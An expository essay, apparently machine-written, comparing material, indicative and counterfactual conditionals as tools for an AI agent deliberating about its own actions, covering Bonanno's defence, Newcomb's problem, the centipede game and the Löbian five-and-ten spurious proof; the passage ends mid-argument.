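# Which theory of conditionals should an AI agent use to reason about its own actions?

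## What an agent needs from statements of the form "if I do this"

A conditional is a statement of the form "if A, then C", where A is called the antecedent and C the consequent. People use conditionals to make decisions. For example, someone might think, "If I take the train, I'll be there by ten. If I drive, I'll be there by eleven. So I'll take the train." Planning software works in much the same way, and its developers have to decide when a conditional counts as true, or how probable it is. Logicians and philosophers have proposed several rules for this. The rules mostly agree about the action the agent ends up taking, but they conflict about the other actions, because the antecedents of those conditionals never come true.

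But an agent needs those other statements too. Bonanno (2020), in *The material conditional is sufficient to model deliberation*, describes the basic pattern: if I take action a the outcome will be x, and if I take action b the outcome will be y. The agent does this for every available action and picks the one with the best outcome. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, likewise start from the idea that it is rational to ask, for each act under consideration, what would happen if one performed it.

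Shaffer (2008), in *Decision Theory, Intelligent Planning and Counterfactuals*, borrows an example from the statistician Leonard Savage. You have five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth egg that may be rotten. You can break the sixth into the bowl, break it into a saucer to check it, or throw it away. Three acts and two possible states of the egg make six conditionals, such as "if I break it into the bowl and it is rotten, I lose the five good eggs". Only one of the six antecedents will come true, but you need all six conditionals to compare the acts. Shaffer argues that a machine planner likewise needs a probability for each of these conditionals.

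### The "if" of elementary logic

The simplest rule is the material conditional of elementary logic, written A ⊃ C. It is false when A is true and C is false, and true in every other case.

| A | C | A ⊃ C |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

So A ⊃ C amounts to "either A is false or C is true". Gottlob Frege made this reading part of modern logic in 1879, and it is now standard in logic textbooks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) gives a decent argument for it. "If it's a square, it has four sides", said of a figure nobody has seen, is true whether the figure turns out to be a square, a rectangle or a triangle. These cases match the three "true" rows of the table. If the truth of a conditional depends only on the truth of its two parts, every conditional must be true in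 those three rows.

The problem is in the bottom two rows. Suppose someone tells you, "if you touch that wire, you will get an electric shock", and you leave the wire alone. Read as a material conditional, the statement is then true whether the wire was live or dead, and so is "if you touch that wire, you will feel nothing". Logicians call a conditional vacuously true when it is true merely because its antecedent is false.

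Many logicians accept this. *In Defence of the Material Conditional* (2026) argues that the supposed faults come from misapplying and misreading the material conditional, not from its meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out another defence, that once you are certain that A is false, you have no use for thoughts beginning "if A", so their truth value hardly matters. That seems reasonable for mathematics but is much less reasonable for decisions, because an agent rejects an action because of what it thinks would follow, and so needs conditionals about actions it doesn't take.

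The philosopher David Lewis imagined someone saying of some wholesome mushrooms, "You won't eat those and live." Because you trust the speaker, you leave the mushrooms alone, and that makes the statement true. An agent that reasons about its own choices can mislead itself in the same way, by avoiding an action because it believes a statement that is true only because it avoids the action.

### "If I do" and "if I were to do"

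English has more than one kind of conditional. Anyone who knows that Kennedy was murdered should accept "if Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", but many such people reject "if Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have". Philosophers call the first kind indicative and the second subjunctive or counterfactual.

The difference between indicative and subjunctive conditionals is harder to identify when they concern future actions. It is unclear whether "if I leave the office at four, I won't get stuck in traffic" really differs from "if I were to leave at four, I wouldn't get stuck in traffic." Bonanno follows the philosopher Keith DeRose in thinking that the "were to" version mainly draws attention to the possibility that the speaker won't leave at four. Gibbard and Harper, however, base their theory of choice on the subjunctive. There is no consensus, and a programmer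 can't work out which rule to write from grammar alone.

A common way to give the subjunctive an exact meaning uses possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way that things could be, and the actual world is one of them. In Robert Stalnaker's 1968 theory, the truth of the warning about the wire depends on what happens in a world where you do touch the wire and everything else differs as little as possible from the actual world. If you get a shock in that world, the warning is true. If the wire is dead, you don't get a shock, and the warning is false even if you actually keep your hands in your pockets.

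### Credence and expected utility

Agents are rarely certain what will follow from what they do, so decision theorists work with credences. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability: someone who thinks rain is as likely as not has a credence of 0.5 in rain. They also give each outcome a utility, a number for how much the agent wants it. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each one weighted by its probability:

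EU(A) = P(S₁ if A) × U(A and S₁) + P(S₂ if A) × U(A and S₂) + …

Here S₁, S₂ and so on are the different states the world might be in.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student who is 90% confident of passing an exam if she studies and 20% confident if she has a fun evening instead. If she studies, passing has utility 1 and failing has utility −8. If she doesn't, passing has utility 5 and failing has utility −2. The expected utility of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

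Studying can be the better choice even though the student would prefer to have had the fun evening whether she passes (5 versus 1) or fails (−2 versus −8), because studying changes her chance of passing. The formula accounts for this through the term "P(S if A)", but leaves the term unexplained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that it can be read as an ordinary conditional probability, the probability of S given A, or as something that tracks what the act causes. The two readings agree in the student's case, but not in every case.

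### Two decision problems

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that wants only money can take a $5 note or a $10 note. It should take the $10, and the problem is to say what reasoning leads it to that choice. Demski and Garrabrant use this problem in *Embedded Agency* (2019) to show how hard such reasoning becomes for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Such an agent can know its own behaviour, and if it knows enough about itself, it will find that taking one of the two notes contradicts what it knows.

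The other problem is due to the physicist William Newcomb, who invented it in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick, who published it in 1969. An open box holds $1,000. A closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the closed box alone or take both. Beforehand, a predictor that is right 99% of the time has forecast the choice. It put the million in the closed box only if it predicted that the agent would leave the open box behind. (Versions differ on the accuracy, and *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has 95%, but the disagreement is the same.)

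| | Predicted: closed box only | Predicted: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in either column, but nearly everyone who takes only the closed box gets $1,000,000, while nearly everyone who takes both gets $1,000.

### Why this is harder for a program

Someone choosing between two banknotes normally doesn't know for certain which one they'll take until they take it. Several philosophers think this uncertainty is part of deciding. Isaac Levi's slogan was "deliberation crowds out prediction". Gaifman's *Self-Reference and the Acyclicity of Rational Choice* (1999) supports a similar restriction with a general ban on circular reasoning about one's choices, much like the rules that Bertrand Russell and others adopted against logical paradoxes. Bonanno simply assumes that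 a deliberating agent considers each available action possible.

A program may lack this ignorance, because its code and input fix its output unless it draws on a truly random source, and it may be able to read the code. Soares and Fallenstein point out in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* that a deterministic program will select exactly one action, so the question of what "would happen" if it selected another looks ill-defined. A human brain might be just as deterministic, but nobody can work out its next decision from a written description of it. If a program's code returns 5 on a given input, then "the program returns 10 on that input" is false in roughly the way that "7 is even" is false. The program itself may be able to prove that the statement is false before it finishes running.

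Soares and Fallenstein give a small example of what can then go wrong. A program can output High, Med or Low, with payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, and it always outputs Low. Anyone who reads its code can prove that it doesn't output Med, and therefore can prove the material conditional "if it outputs Med, the payoff is 3", even though the real payoff of Med is 2. This conditional is misleading in the same way as Lewis's mushroom warning, but here it also has a proof. In the five-and-ten problem, a proof of this general kind can lead a program to take the $5.

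### Four tests for a conditional

These cases suggest what to ask of any rule for "if I do this".

1. The conditional doesn't come out true merely because the agent doesn't take the action.
2. It can tell actions apart, so that an agent can accept "if I take the $10, I get $10" and reject "if I take the $10, I get nothing".
3. It still works when the agent knows what it will choose.
4. It is good advice: an agent that acts on it chooses well.

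Avoiding vacuous truth isn't enough to tell actions apart. A rule that made every conditional about a rejected action false would have no vacuous truths of this kind, but it wouldn't help the agent choose. As *Deliberationally Useless Conditionals* (2018) points out, "if you take a cab, you will not be late" is useless as advice when "if you take a cab, you will be late" is equally warranted. The material conditional has this problem even when the agent is uncertain what it will do. Suppose an agent has a credence of only 1% that it will take the $10. Then its credence in "I take the $10 ⊃ I get nothing" must be at least 99%, because it is 99% sure that the antecedent is false. The same is true of "I take the $10 ⊃ I get $10".

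Philosophers who side with Levi would say that a conditional needn't work for an agent that knows its own choice, because such an agent has stopped deliberating. Lewis says something close to this in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*: someone who is still deliberating is not yet sure what they will do. This describes people fairly well, at least at the moment of choice, though the economist Itzhak Gilboa notes that you can be quite sure today that you won't jump out of the window tomorrow. For a program, this uncertainty is a design requirement that someone has to find a way to enforce. If they fail, conditional probability doesn't work either. Demski and Garrabrant show that the probability of an outcome given an action the agent is certain it won't take is 0/0, which is undefined.

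Some conditionals are reasonable predictions but clearly bad guides to action. In *Deliberationally Useless Conditionals*, Bob sees his friend Charlie in a Maserati dealership and concludes that if Charlie buys one of the cars, he can also afford a luxury hotel. Bob's conclusion is reasonable because people who buy Maseratis tend to be rich. But Charlie is not rich, and buying the car would leave him even less able to afford the hotel.

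People disagree, however, about Newcomb's problem. Those who take both boxes think "if I take only the closed box, I will be a millionaire" is another Maserati conditional, because the choice is a sign of the million but doesn't put it there. They add that a friend who could see inside the closed box would always tell you to take both. Those who take one box reply that they are the ones who end up with the money. The cases also differ in that Charlie already knows his bank balance, whereas the agent can't see into the box.

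People still disagree about Newcomb's problem. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), letters to *Scientific American* after Martin Gardner's 1973 column on the problem favoured one box by 5 to 2. Philosophers lean the other way. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results* for 2020, 39% of the 1,071 who answered accepted or leaned toward two boxes, 31% toward one, and 31% gave some other answer. Lewis, a two-boxer, called the argument over who ends up richer a standoff. He also observed that one-boxers find indicative conditionals convincing, while two-boxers find counterfactual ones convincing. If he's right, Newcomb's problem can't be a neutral test of conditionals, because people's verdicts on it already depend on which conditional they trust. The five-and-ten problem is a safer test here, since everyone agrees that the agent should take the $10.

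## The material conditional while every action is still open

Bonanno defends the material conditional, even though the wire and mushroom examples seem to count against it. He claims that someone who hasn't yet chosen can manage with statements of the form "either I don't take action a, or the outcome is x", but not that the material conditional captures every English "if". Its appeal is that it is simpler than the possible-worlds conditional, since it needs only "and", "or" and "not" rather than a separate similarity ordering of worlds for each world.

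A reviewer told Bonanno that anyone who wants to build AI probably has to model the reasoning process. He replied that he was asking how much logical apparatus deliberation requires, not how to implement deliberation. Still, if he is right, an agent's designer could use a much simpler rule than most philosophers think is necessary.

### Bob in the shower

In Bonanno's model, the environment consists of the relevant facts that the agent's choice doesn't affect. A fixed function R takes the agent's action and the environment and returns an outcome. The model represents the agent's beliefs as the set of possible worlds the agent can't rule out. The agent believes a statement if it is true in every world in that set.

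His example is a man called Bob who wants a hot shower in an Italian hotel. The left faucet has no label and the right one has a "c". Bob takes "c" to mean cold, but it stands for *caldo*, which means hot. There are four possible worlds:

| World | Hot water is on the | Bob turns | He gets | left ⊃ hot | left ⊃ cold | right ⊃ hot | right ⊃ cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | right | left | cold | false | true | true | true |
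| β | left | left | hot | true | false | true | true |
| γ | left | right | cold | true | true | false | true |
| δ | right | right | hot | true | true | true | false |

Each row contains two vacuous truths, about the faucet that Bob leaves alone. But Bob is sure that the hot water is on the left, so he considers only β and γ possible. "Left ⊃ hot" and "right ⊃ cold" are true in both, so he believes them. He doesn't believe "left ⊃ cold", because it is false in β, or "right ⊃ hot", because it is false in γ. He turns the left faucet and gets cold water, since the actual world is α. He believes the right conditionals given his mistake about the plumbing.

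The vacuous truths do no harm because Bob doesn't yet know which faucet he will turn. In γ, "left ⊃ cold" is true only because he turns the right faucet, but he also considers β possible, and there he turns the left one and the conditional is false. Bonanno's assumption A1 requires that, for every available action, the agent considers possible at least one world in which it takes that action. Given A1, the agent can't believe both "a ⊃ x" and "a ⊃ y" when x and y are incompatible, because in at least one of the worlds it considers possible it takes action a, and x and y can't both be true there. Without β, Bob would be certain of turning the right faucet, and he would believe both "left ⊃ hot" and "left ⊃ cold".

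So under A1 the material conditional passes the first two tests for what the agent believes, but still fails them for what is true. In α, "right ⊃ hot" and "right ⊃ cold" are both true. Bonanno can accept that because he judges choices by the agent's beliefs. In δ, for example, Bob turns the right faucet and gets his hot shower, but Bonanno counts him as irrational because Bob expected cold water.

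A1 stops holding once Bob makes up his mind. He then knows he will turn the left faucet, so he believes every material conditional whose antecedent is that he turns the right one. Bonanno grants this and uses a different rule after the choice, under which "if I were to turn the right faucet, I would get cold water" is assertable just when Bob believed the matching material conditional before the choice. In effect, the agent remembers its earlier conclusions instead of working out new ones. This works if every action was open at some earlier stage and nothing surprising has happened since.

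### Where the causal information comes from

Bonanno thinks material conditionals can capture how outcomes depend on actions, but the function R seems to capture this already. R excludes some worlds from the table before any conditional is evaluated, such as one in which the hot water is on the left, Bob turns the left faucet, and cold water comes out. To define R, Bonanno has to decide what would come out of the right faucet in a hotel where Bob turns the left one. One of his reviewers noted that you could read an ordinary decision table as a list of counterfactuals. If so, the agent can do without counterfactuals only because whoever built the model has already decided which ones are true.

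This is fine for some software. A planner that comes with a simulator has a function like R, and it can run the simulator once for each action. An agent that has to discover what its actions lead to doesn't start with such a function, and Bonanno's argument doesn't help it find one.

Bonanno also requires the environment to be independent of the action. If the agent thinks it might take one action in a given environment, it must think it might take any other available action there. Any credences it has about the environment must be the same whichever action it supposes. Outcomes can still depend on the action. Suppose that only smoking with a certain gene causes cancer, and someone is 70% sure they have the gene. Their risk of cancer is 70% if they smoke and zero if they don't, but they are 70% sure of having the gene either way.

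Independence keeps Charlie from accepting the Maserati conditional from the previous section. If he thinks he might buy the car while rich, he must also think he might buy it while poor, and in that world he can't afford the hotel. Independence also implies that the agent should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Let p be the agent's credence that the closed box holds the million. Independence makes p the same for both actions, so taking the closed box alone is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is.

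This verdict comes from the independence assumption, not from the material conditional. Without that assumption, an agent that is certain the predictor never errs considers only two worlds possible: it takes only the closed box and gets $1,000,000, or it takes both and gets $1,000. A1 holds, because each action occurs in one of these worlds. The agent believes "closed box only ⊃ $1,000,000" and "both boxes ⊃ $1,000", so it takes only the closed box. A one-boxer and a two-boxer can therefore both use material conditionals and disagree about independence.

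Bonanno defends independence with a case that the philosopher Andy Egan invented. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like a world without psychopaths, but he would rather stay alive, and a friend says that only a psychopath would press such a button. Egan thinks Paul shouldn't press it. In Bonanno's version, Paul has examined his life and is sure that he isn't a psychopath. His friend then cites a study in which every psychopath was equally sure. If psychopaths are 1% of the population and 5% of everyone else is that confident, Paul's credence that he is a psychopath should rise to about 17%. If that is enough to make him decide not to press, the friend adds that every psychopath in the study pressed a dummy button, so Paul's new plan is proof that he isn't one, and he should go back to planning to press.

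Bonanno concludes that a deliberating agent shouldn't treat its own beliefs or choices as evidence at all. That is a broad conclusion to draw from this example. The example shows that such evidence can lead an agent's reasoning back to where it started, but only with a second, carefully designed finding, which Egan's story lacks. Bonanno himself lets Paul take account of how common psychopaths are.

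### Can an agent predict its own choice?

The other premise to test is A1, which Bonanno bases on the view behind Levi's slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn stated the idea more strictly, holding that an adequate model of decision must contain no subjective probabilities for acts. (Both Levi and Spohn allow credences about choices the agent will face later.) Spohn's rule is much stronger than A1. An agent that is 95% confident it will take the $5 satisfies A1, because it hasn't ruled out the $10, but it breaks Spohn's rule.

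One argument for the stricter rule concerns betting. Rabinowicz (2002) explains in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* that Spohn and Levi tie credences to the odds at which someone would bet. Suppose you can pay $1 for a bet that pays $20 if you take the $5 note. You should buy the bet and take the $5, however unlikely you thought that was a minute ago. Your willingness to bet shows what the bet is worth to you, but not how probable you found the act. If a credence is just a betting rate, you have no credence about whether you will take the $5.

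Rabinowicz wasn't persuaded that the case for the thesis is compelling, or that the thesis matters as much to the theory of rational choice as its supporters think. Levi replied in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, an essay for Rabinowicz's 60th birthday.

The philosopher Alan Hájek rejects the thesis altogether. *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) sorts the arguments for it into those about agency, vacuity, betting and decision theory, and rebuts them in turn. He adds that people deliberate constantly, so if the thesis were true, rational people would always have gaps in their credences. Those gaps would cause trouble for basic parts of probability theory as philosophers use it, including the usual definition of conditional probability.

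Some of the dispute is about words. According to *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction*, by Liu and Price, the thesis holds on a model in the spirit of Frank Ramsey, where betting behaviour defines credence, but fails on a trivial extension of that model. Vavova, replying to Hájek, describes a milder version of the thesis, that it isn't rational to take predictions of your own choice into account while deliberating. On that version, you could have the prediction as long as you didn't use it.

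The milder version seems more relevant to a program, whose credences can be stored numbers. A designer could add a component that outputs 0.95 for "I will take the $5". Hájek's reply, if it works, leaves A1 unrefuted but removes Bonanno's reason for excluding probabilities of actions from the model. Without that exclusion, the material conditional faces serious problems.

### Material conditionals as weights

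Suppose an agent in the five-and-ten problem is 95% sure it will take the $5. It knows that each note is worth its face value. It considers three outcomes: getting $5, getting $10, and a $100 fine that neither action would cause. To calculate an action's expected utility, it weights each outcome by the probability of the material conditional "if I take this action, this outcome occurs." That probability equals 1 minus the probability that the agent takes the action and the outcome doesn't occur.

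| Outcome | Value | P(take $10 ⊃ outcome) | P(take $5 ⊃ outcome) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | −100 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Get $5 | 5 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Get $10 | 10 | 1 | 0.05 |

Multiplying and adding gives:

Taking $10: 0.95 × (−100) + 0.95 × 5 + 1 × 10 = −80.25

Taking $5: 0.05 × (−100) + 1 × 5 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.5

So the agent takes the $5. The negative total comes from the fine, whose weight of 0.95 is just the agent's confidence that it won't take the $10.

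The weights for taking the $10 add up to 2.9, but the probabilities of three mutually exclusive outcomes should add up to 1. If each action's weights are scaled to add up to 1, the totals become about −27.7 for the $10 and 0.45 for the $5, so the agent still prefers the $5. Removing the fine reverses the choice, with totals of 14.75 for the $10 and 5.5 for the $5, even though the fine was never going to happen. The result also depends on what the agent expects to do. If it starts out 95% sure of taking the $10, the totals are 5.25 for the $10 and −80.5 for the $5. With these values, any agent that is more than about 51% sure it will take the $5 prefers the $5.

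An agent that weights outcomes by the probability of the material conditional, P(A ⊃ C), reasons "I will probably do it, so I should". *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) points out that such reasoning is always fallacious, and that an agent can avoid it while still assigning probabilities to its own acts. In both evidential and causal decision theory, the probability of an act cancels out of its expected utility. For example, the conditional probability that the agent gets $10 given that it takes the $10 is 1, whether it thinks it has a 5% or a 50% chance of taking it. (If the chance is exactly zero, the conditional probability is undefined on the standard definition.) The trouble comes from using P(A ⊃ C) as the weight, because its value can change with the probability of the act.

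Bonanno avoids this problem because he gives no probabilities to acts. As he says, a material conditional about an act then has no probability either. He instead uses the agent's credences about the environment to calculate how probable the outcome is if the agent takes the action. If Bob is 80% sure that the hot water is on the left, the left faucet has an 80% chance of giving hot water and the right one 20%. These numbers are sensible, but the calculation no longer uses the material conditional. It needs only R and the probabilities of the environments, as in an ordinary decision table. So his argument covers agents like Bob, who are sure what each action leads to, but it doesn't show that the material conditional is enough for an agent that has to weigh risks.

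### Pete, Gus and a true but useless conditional

A1 protects an agent from its own vacuous conditionals, but the agent may also hear conditionals from other people. Bonanno discusses a card game simplified from DeRose's version of an example by Gibbard. Pete and Gus each hold one card from a deck of three, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Pete can quit and keep the $1,000 he has already won, or he can play, doubling his money if his card is higher than Gus's and losing it all if his card is lower. Pete holds the 1 and Gus holds the 2.

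Zack has seen only Gus's card. He is certain that Pete won't play if Pete knows his own card is lower, so he writes in a note, "If Pete plays, he will win." Jack has seen both cards and writes, "If Pete plays, he will lose."

Neither observer has made a mistake. Zack considers two worlds possible. In one, Pete holds the 1 and quits, and in the other he holds the 3, plays and wins. "Plays ⊃ wins" is true in both. If Pete does quit, both notes are true as material conditionals. Gibbard thought two such statements couldn't both be true and concluded that indicative conditionals aren't true or false at all. Bonanno thinks each note should be read relative to what its writer knows.

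Zack's note would cost Pete $1,000 if he took it as advice. Pete doesn't believe the note, because he can see his own card and he loses in every world where he plays. But if Pete also believes that he is rational, he rules out those worlds, because a rational Pete with a 1 quits. He then believes both "plays ⊃ wins" and "plays ⊃ loses", and A1 no longer holds. Bonanno accepts that, on his approach, a deliberating agent can't know that its next choice will be rational. This is awkward for a designer who wants a program to trust its own decision procedure, and more so if the program can prove what it will choose.

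DeRose thinks Zack's conditional is useless to Pete because it rests on backtracking. Zack supposes that Pete plays, infers that a good card must have led him to play, and only then infers that he wins. Jack infers the loss directly from the play. DeRose's view also suggests that a one-boxer in Newcomb's problem is like someone who takes Zack's note as good advice.

Krzyżanowska, in *Deliberationally Useless Conditionals*, agrees about how Zack reasons but doesn't think backtracking is the problem. Her first counterexample is "if Malcolm wants to have a well-paid job, he should study law." You might reach this by reasoning back from the job to the degree, yet it is useful advice. The example isn't very convincing, because "he should" already marks the sentence as a recommendation, and a referee pointed out that one could reach it without backtracking. Her other example is better. Felix finds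 a loud purple suede jacket, and a friend who thinks she has seen him in it says that if he wears that jacket, he will be able to wear just about anything. This doesn't help Felix if he is shy and hopes the jacket will make him confident. Krzyżanowska thinks the friend isn't reasoning back to a cause. DeRose might answer that Felix's confidence would have to come before he wore the jacket.

On her own account, a conditional is useless for deliberation when getting from the antecedent to the consequent requires an inference to the best explanation. The best explanation of Pete's playing is that he has the higher card, and the best explanation of Charlie's buying a Maserati is that he is rich. By contrast, "if Charlie buys a Maserati, he will have to pay at least €100,000" needs no such inference, and Charlie can use it. A useful conditional doesn't have to be causal. "If you get a Golden Retriever,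 it will be a friendly dog" is good advice, though buying the dog doesn't make it friendly.

She leaves open exactly how a conditional has to depend on an explanation in order to be useless. But on both her view and DeRose's, you have to know how the speaker reached a conditional to recognise that it is useless. Its truth value and probability aren't enough. A program that stores only "plays ⊃ wins" has no record of how the conditional was reached.

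### Conditional belief as readiness to infer

Mellor and Bradley (2020), in *Conditionals*, start from the role of conditional beliefs in decisions. They argue that to believe "if P then Q" is to be disposed to infer Q on coming to believe P. The conditional is true when this inference is safe, meaning that it wouldn't lead from a true belief in P to a false belief in Q.

Mellor and Bradley imagine a traveller deciding whether to pay extra to fly first class. The traveller would most like to fly first class without paying, and gives up on that only because they believe "if I don't pay extra, I won't fly first class". Together with "if I pay extra, I will fly first class", this leaves two possibilities, paying and flying first class or doing neither, and the traveller picks one. Mellor and Bradley argue that both conditionals must be true whichever the traveller chooses, just as salt is soluble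 even while it sits in the jar. Otherwise the truth of the conditionals couldn't explain why paying was the right way to get the seat.

Material conditionals can't explain why paying was necessary. Suppose the traveller pays. Then "I don't pay ⊃ I fly first class" and "I don't pay ⊃ I don't fly first class" are both true, and the first would mean that paying was unnecessary. Mellor and Bradley add that nobody could believe both, since nobody can be ready to infer contradictory conclusions from the same premise. Bonanno can answer the point about belief, because under A1 his agent doesn't believe both. His answer to the point about truth is weaker, because his model can explain why paying was necessary only by appeal to R.

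Mellor and Bradley's own theory doesn't fully separate good advice from bad. Suppose Anna is too ill to finish a marathon and too sensible to run one in that state. They count "if Anna does run, she will finish" as true and "if Anna were to run, she would finish" as false. The first conditional is just like Zack's note. They distinguish the two by saying that, for the first, only evidence that Anna is actually running would make anyone ready to infer that she finishes. An agent that used their theory would need to track this difference in its own conditionals. They also count every conditional with an impossible antecedent as true, because an inference from a premise that can't be true can never lead from truth to falsehood. Conditionals about logically impossible actions are therefore again vacuously true.

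### Moves that never come up

In a game, a player also needs conditionals about other players' moves and about the player's own later moves, including some at turns the game never reaches. In a passage that Bonanno quotes, the game theorist Robert Aumann wrote that one can't discuss decision making "without substantive conditionals and counterfactuals". A substantive conditional, unlike a material one, isn't true merely because its antecedent is false.

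Aumann (1998) applies the contrast to rationality in *On the Centipede Game*. A player is substantively rational if they would choose rationally at every one of their turns, including turns they know won't come. They are materially rational if a material conditional is true for each of their turns, namely that either the turn doesn't come or they choose rationally at it.

In the centipede game, Ann and Bob (a different Bob) take turns, and whoever's turn it is can end the game or pass. A version with four turns has these payoffs:

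| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann ends it on turn 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Bob ends it on turn 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Ann ends it on turn 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Bob ends it on turn 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Nobody ends it | 6 | 5 |

The standard argument, backward induction, starts at the end. On turn 4 Bob would rather have 6 than 5, so he would end the game. Knowing this, Ann would end it on turn 3, to get 4 instead of 3. By the same reasoning Bob would end it on turn 2, and Ann ends it on turn 1, though both would do better if they reached turn 3. The argument relies on claims about turns 2, 3 and 4, which the players never reach. In *Counterfactuals in Wonderland*, Samet (1997) compares it to Humpty Dumpty, who is sure he will never fall off his wall and equally sure that the King's men would pick him up if he did.

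Under A1, Ann considers worlds in which she passes and Bob gets his turn, so her material conditionals about turn 2 aren't vacuous. But if she is certain that Bob would then end the game, none of her worlds contains a turn 3, so every material conditional about what happens on turn 3 is vacuously true in all of them.

In 1995 Aumann proved that if the players' substantive rationality is common knowledge (everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on), play follows backward induction in every game where the players move in turn and see all earlier moves. Common knowledge of material rationality isn't enough in general, but in 1998 he showed that it is enough in the centipede game. Suppose it is common knowledge at the start that both players will choose rationally at every turn that comes, and take the latest turn that could come under that assumption. If this isn't turn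 1, the player who moves just before it knows that the game will end on the next turn, and could get one more unit by ending it now. Passing would then be irrational at a turn that does come, which contradicts the assumption. So the latest turn is turn 1, and Ann ends the game there.

This is probably the best result the material reading has in games, because the proof assumes nothing about how players would behave on turns that are never reached. But Aumann says only that the counterfactual part is "much smaller", and some of it remains in his definition of rationality, under which a player is rational if there is no other strategy that the player knows would have given a higher payoff.

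## The material conditional when the agent can prove what it will do

Bonanno's defence of the material conditional depends on A1, the assumption that a deliberating agent hasn't ruled out any of its actions. But a program that can read its own code might prove that it won't take some of them. Demski and Garrabrant show a possible consequence using a small proof-based agent, a program that chooses by searching for proofs of what follows from each of its possible outputs. In the five-and-ten problem, this agent always takes the $5 if it has enough time to search.

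### The agent and its universe

The example has two programs. A is the agent, and U is its universe, which returns the amount of money the agent ends up with.

```
A():
    try every pair of values for x and y from 0, 5 and 10
    until time runs out, look for a proof of this:
        (A() = 5 ⊃ U() = x) and (A() = 10 ⊃ U() = y)
    if a proof turns up with x > y: return 5
    otherwise: return 10

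U():
    if A() = 5: return 5
    if A() = 10: return 10
```

The programs can refer to their own code and to each other's through quining, a standard programming trick. The agent takes the $5 only if it proves that the $5 is worth more than the $10. Since $10 is more than $5, you would expect its search for a proof to fail and the agent to take the $10.

### Provability and Löb's theorem

A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. A proof is a finite list of statements, each either an axiom or derived from earlier statements by one of the rules, so a computer can check it. The usual example of a formal system is Peano arithmetic (PA), whose axioms describe the whole numbers. Numbers can encode the steps of a computation, so PA can prove things about what programs output. Logicians call a system sound if everything it proves is true, and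 they generally take PA to be sound.

Numbers can also encode proofs, so "There is a proof of P in PA" is a statement about numbers. It is written □P and can appear inside PA's own proofs. Levine (2026) stresses in *Math for AI safety* that □P, a sentence that can be used within PA, is different from our claim, made from outside PA, that PA proves P.

If PA is sound, then □P ⊃ P ("if P is provable in PA, then P") is true for every P. By Löb's theorem (1955), however, PA can prove □P ⊃ P only if it can prove P. When P is a contradiction, this gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent.

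The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence S that refers to itself and is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". Suppose S is provable. Then PA proves "if S is provable, then P". PA can also check the proof of S, so it proves that S is provable, and therefore proves P. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if S is provable, then P is provable". The theorem assumes that PA also proves "if P is provable, then P". Together, these two statements imply "if S is provable, then P", which is equivalent to S. So PA proves S, and therefore P.

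So to show that P is provable, it is enough to show inside PA that if P is provable, then P is true. This can work when P is about a program that acts on the proofs it finds, because a proof of P can lead the program to make P true. It doesn't help with "7 is even", because a proof wouldn't change the number 7.

### Why the agent takes the $5

Let P be the sentence "(A() = 5 ⊃ U() = 5) and (A() = 10 ⊃ U() = 0)". In words, if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing.

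1. Suppose P is provable.
2. Then the agent finds a proof with x > y, because P has x = 5 and y = 0.
3. So the agent returns 5.
4. U returns 5 when the agent returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
5. The agent returns 5, so "A() = 10" is false, and "A() = 10 ⊃ U() = 0" is true.
6. Both halves are true, so P is true.
7. Steps 1 to 6 rely only on the code of the two programs, which PA can follow. So PA proves "if P is provable, then P".
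8. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
9. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The fifth step is strange, since "If I take the $10, I get $0" becomes true there only because the agent doesn't take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call the result a spurious proof. Some logics, covered in the next section, reject the fifth step.

Everything the agent has proved is true. PA can also prove the sentence with x = 5 and y = 10 directly from U's code, but the agent's code doesn't use that proof because it acts only when x is greater than y. Together the two sentences imply that the agent won't take the $10, since U would otherwise have to return both 0 and 10. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the agent can't get rid of the error by learning or thinking more. If the agent rechecks the proof, it finds no mistake.

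Step 2 needs the search to last long enough, so the full argument uses a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses such a version for programs with a limited proof search, with results checked in the proof checker Lean 4. It is less clear how long the search must last, and Levine lists as an open problem how much longer the proof of P can be than the proof of "if P is provable, then P". An agent that runs out of time before it finds the proof takes the $10 by default, so in this example more computing power makes the choice worse.

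### A false antecedent, a contradiction and a self-fulfilling belief

A common explanation of this failure is that anything follows from a falsehood. That is too quick, because three different things are going on.

The antecedent is false for every action an agent rejects, but that alone doesn't cause trouble. Suppose you give a reasoner U's code, but not A's, and tell it to assume that A returns 10. Even if the assumption is false, the reasoner correctly concludes that U returns 10 and can't derive that U returns 0. A formal system can refute an assumption only if the assumption conflicts with its other premises.

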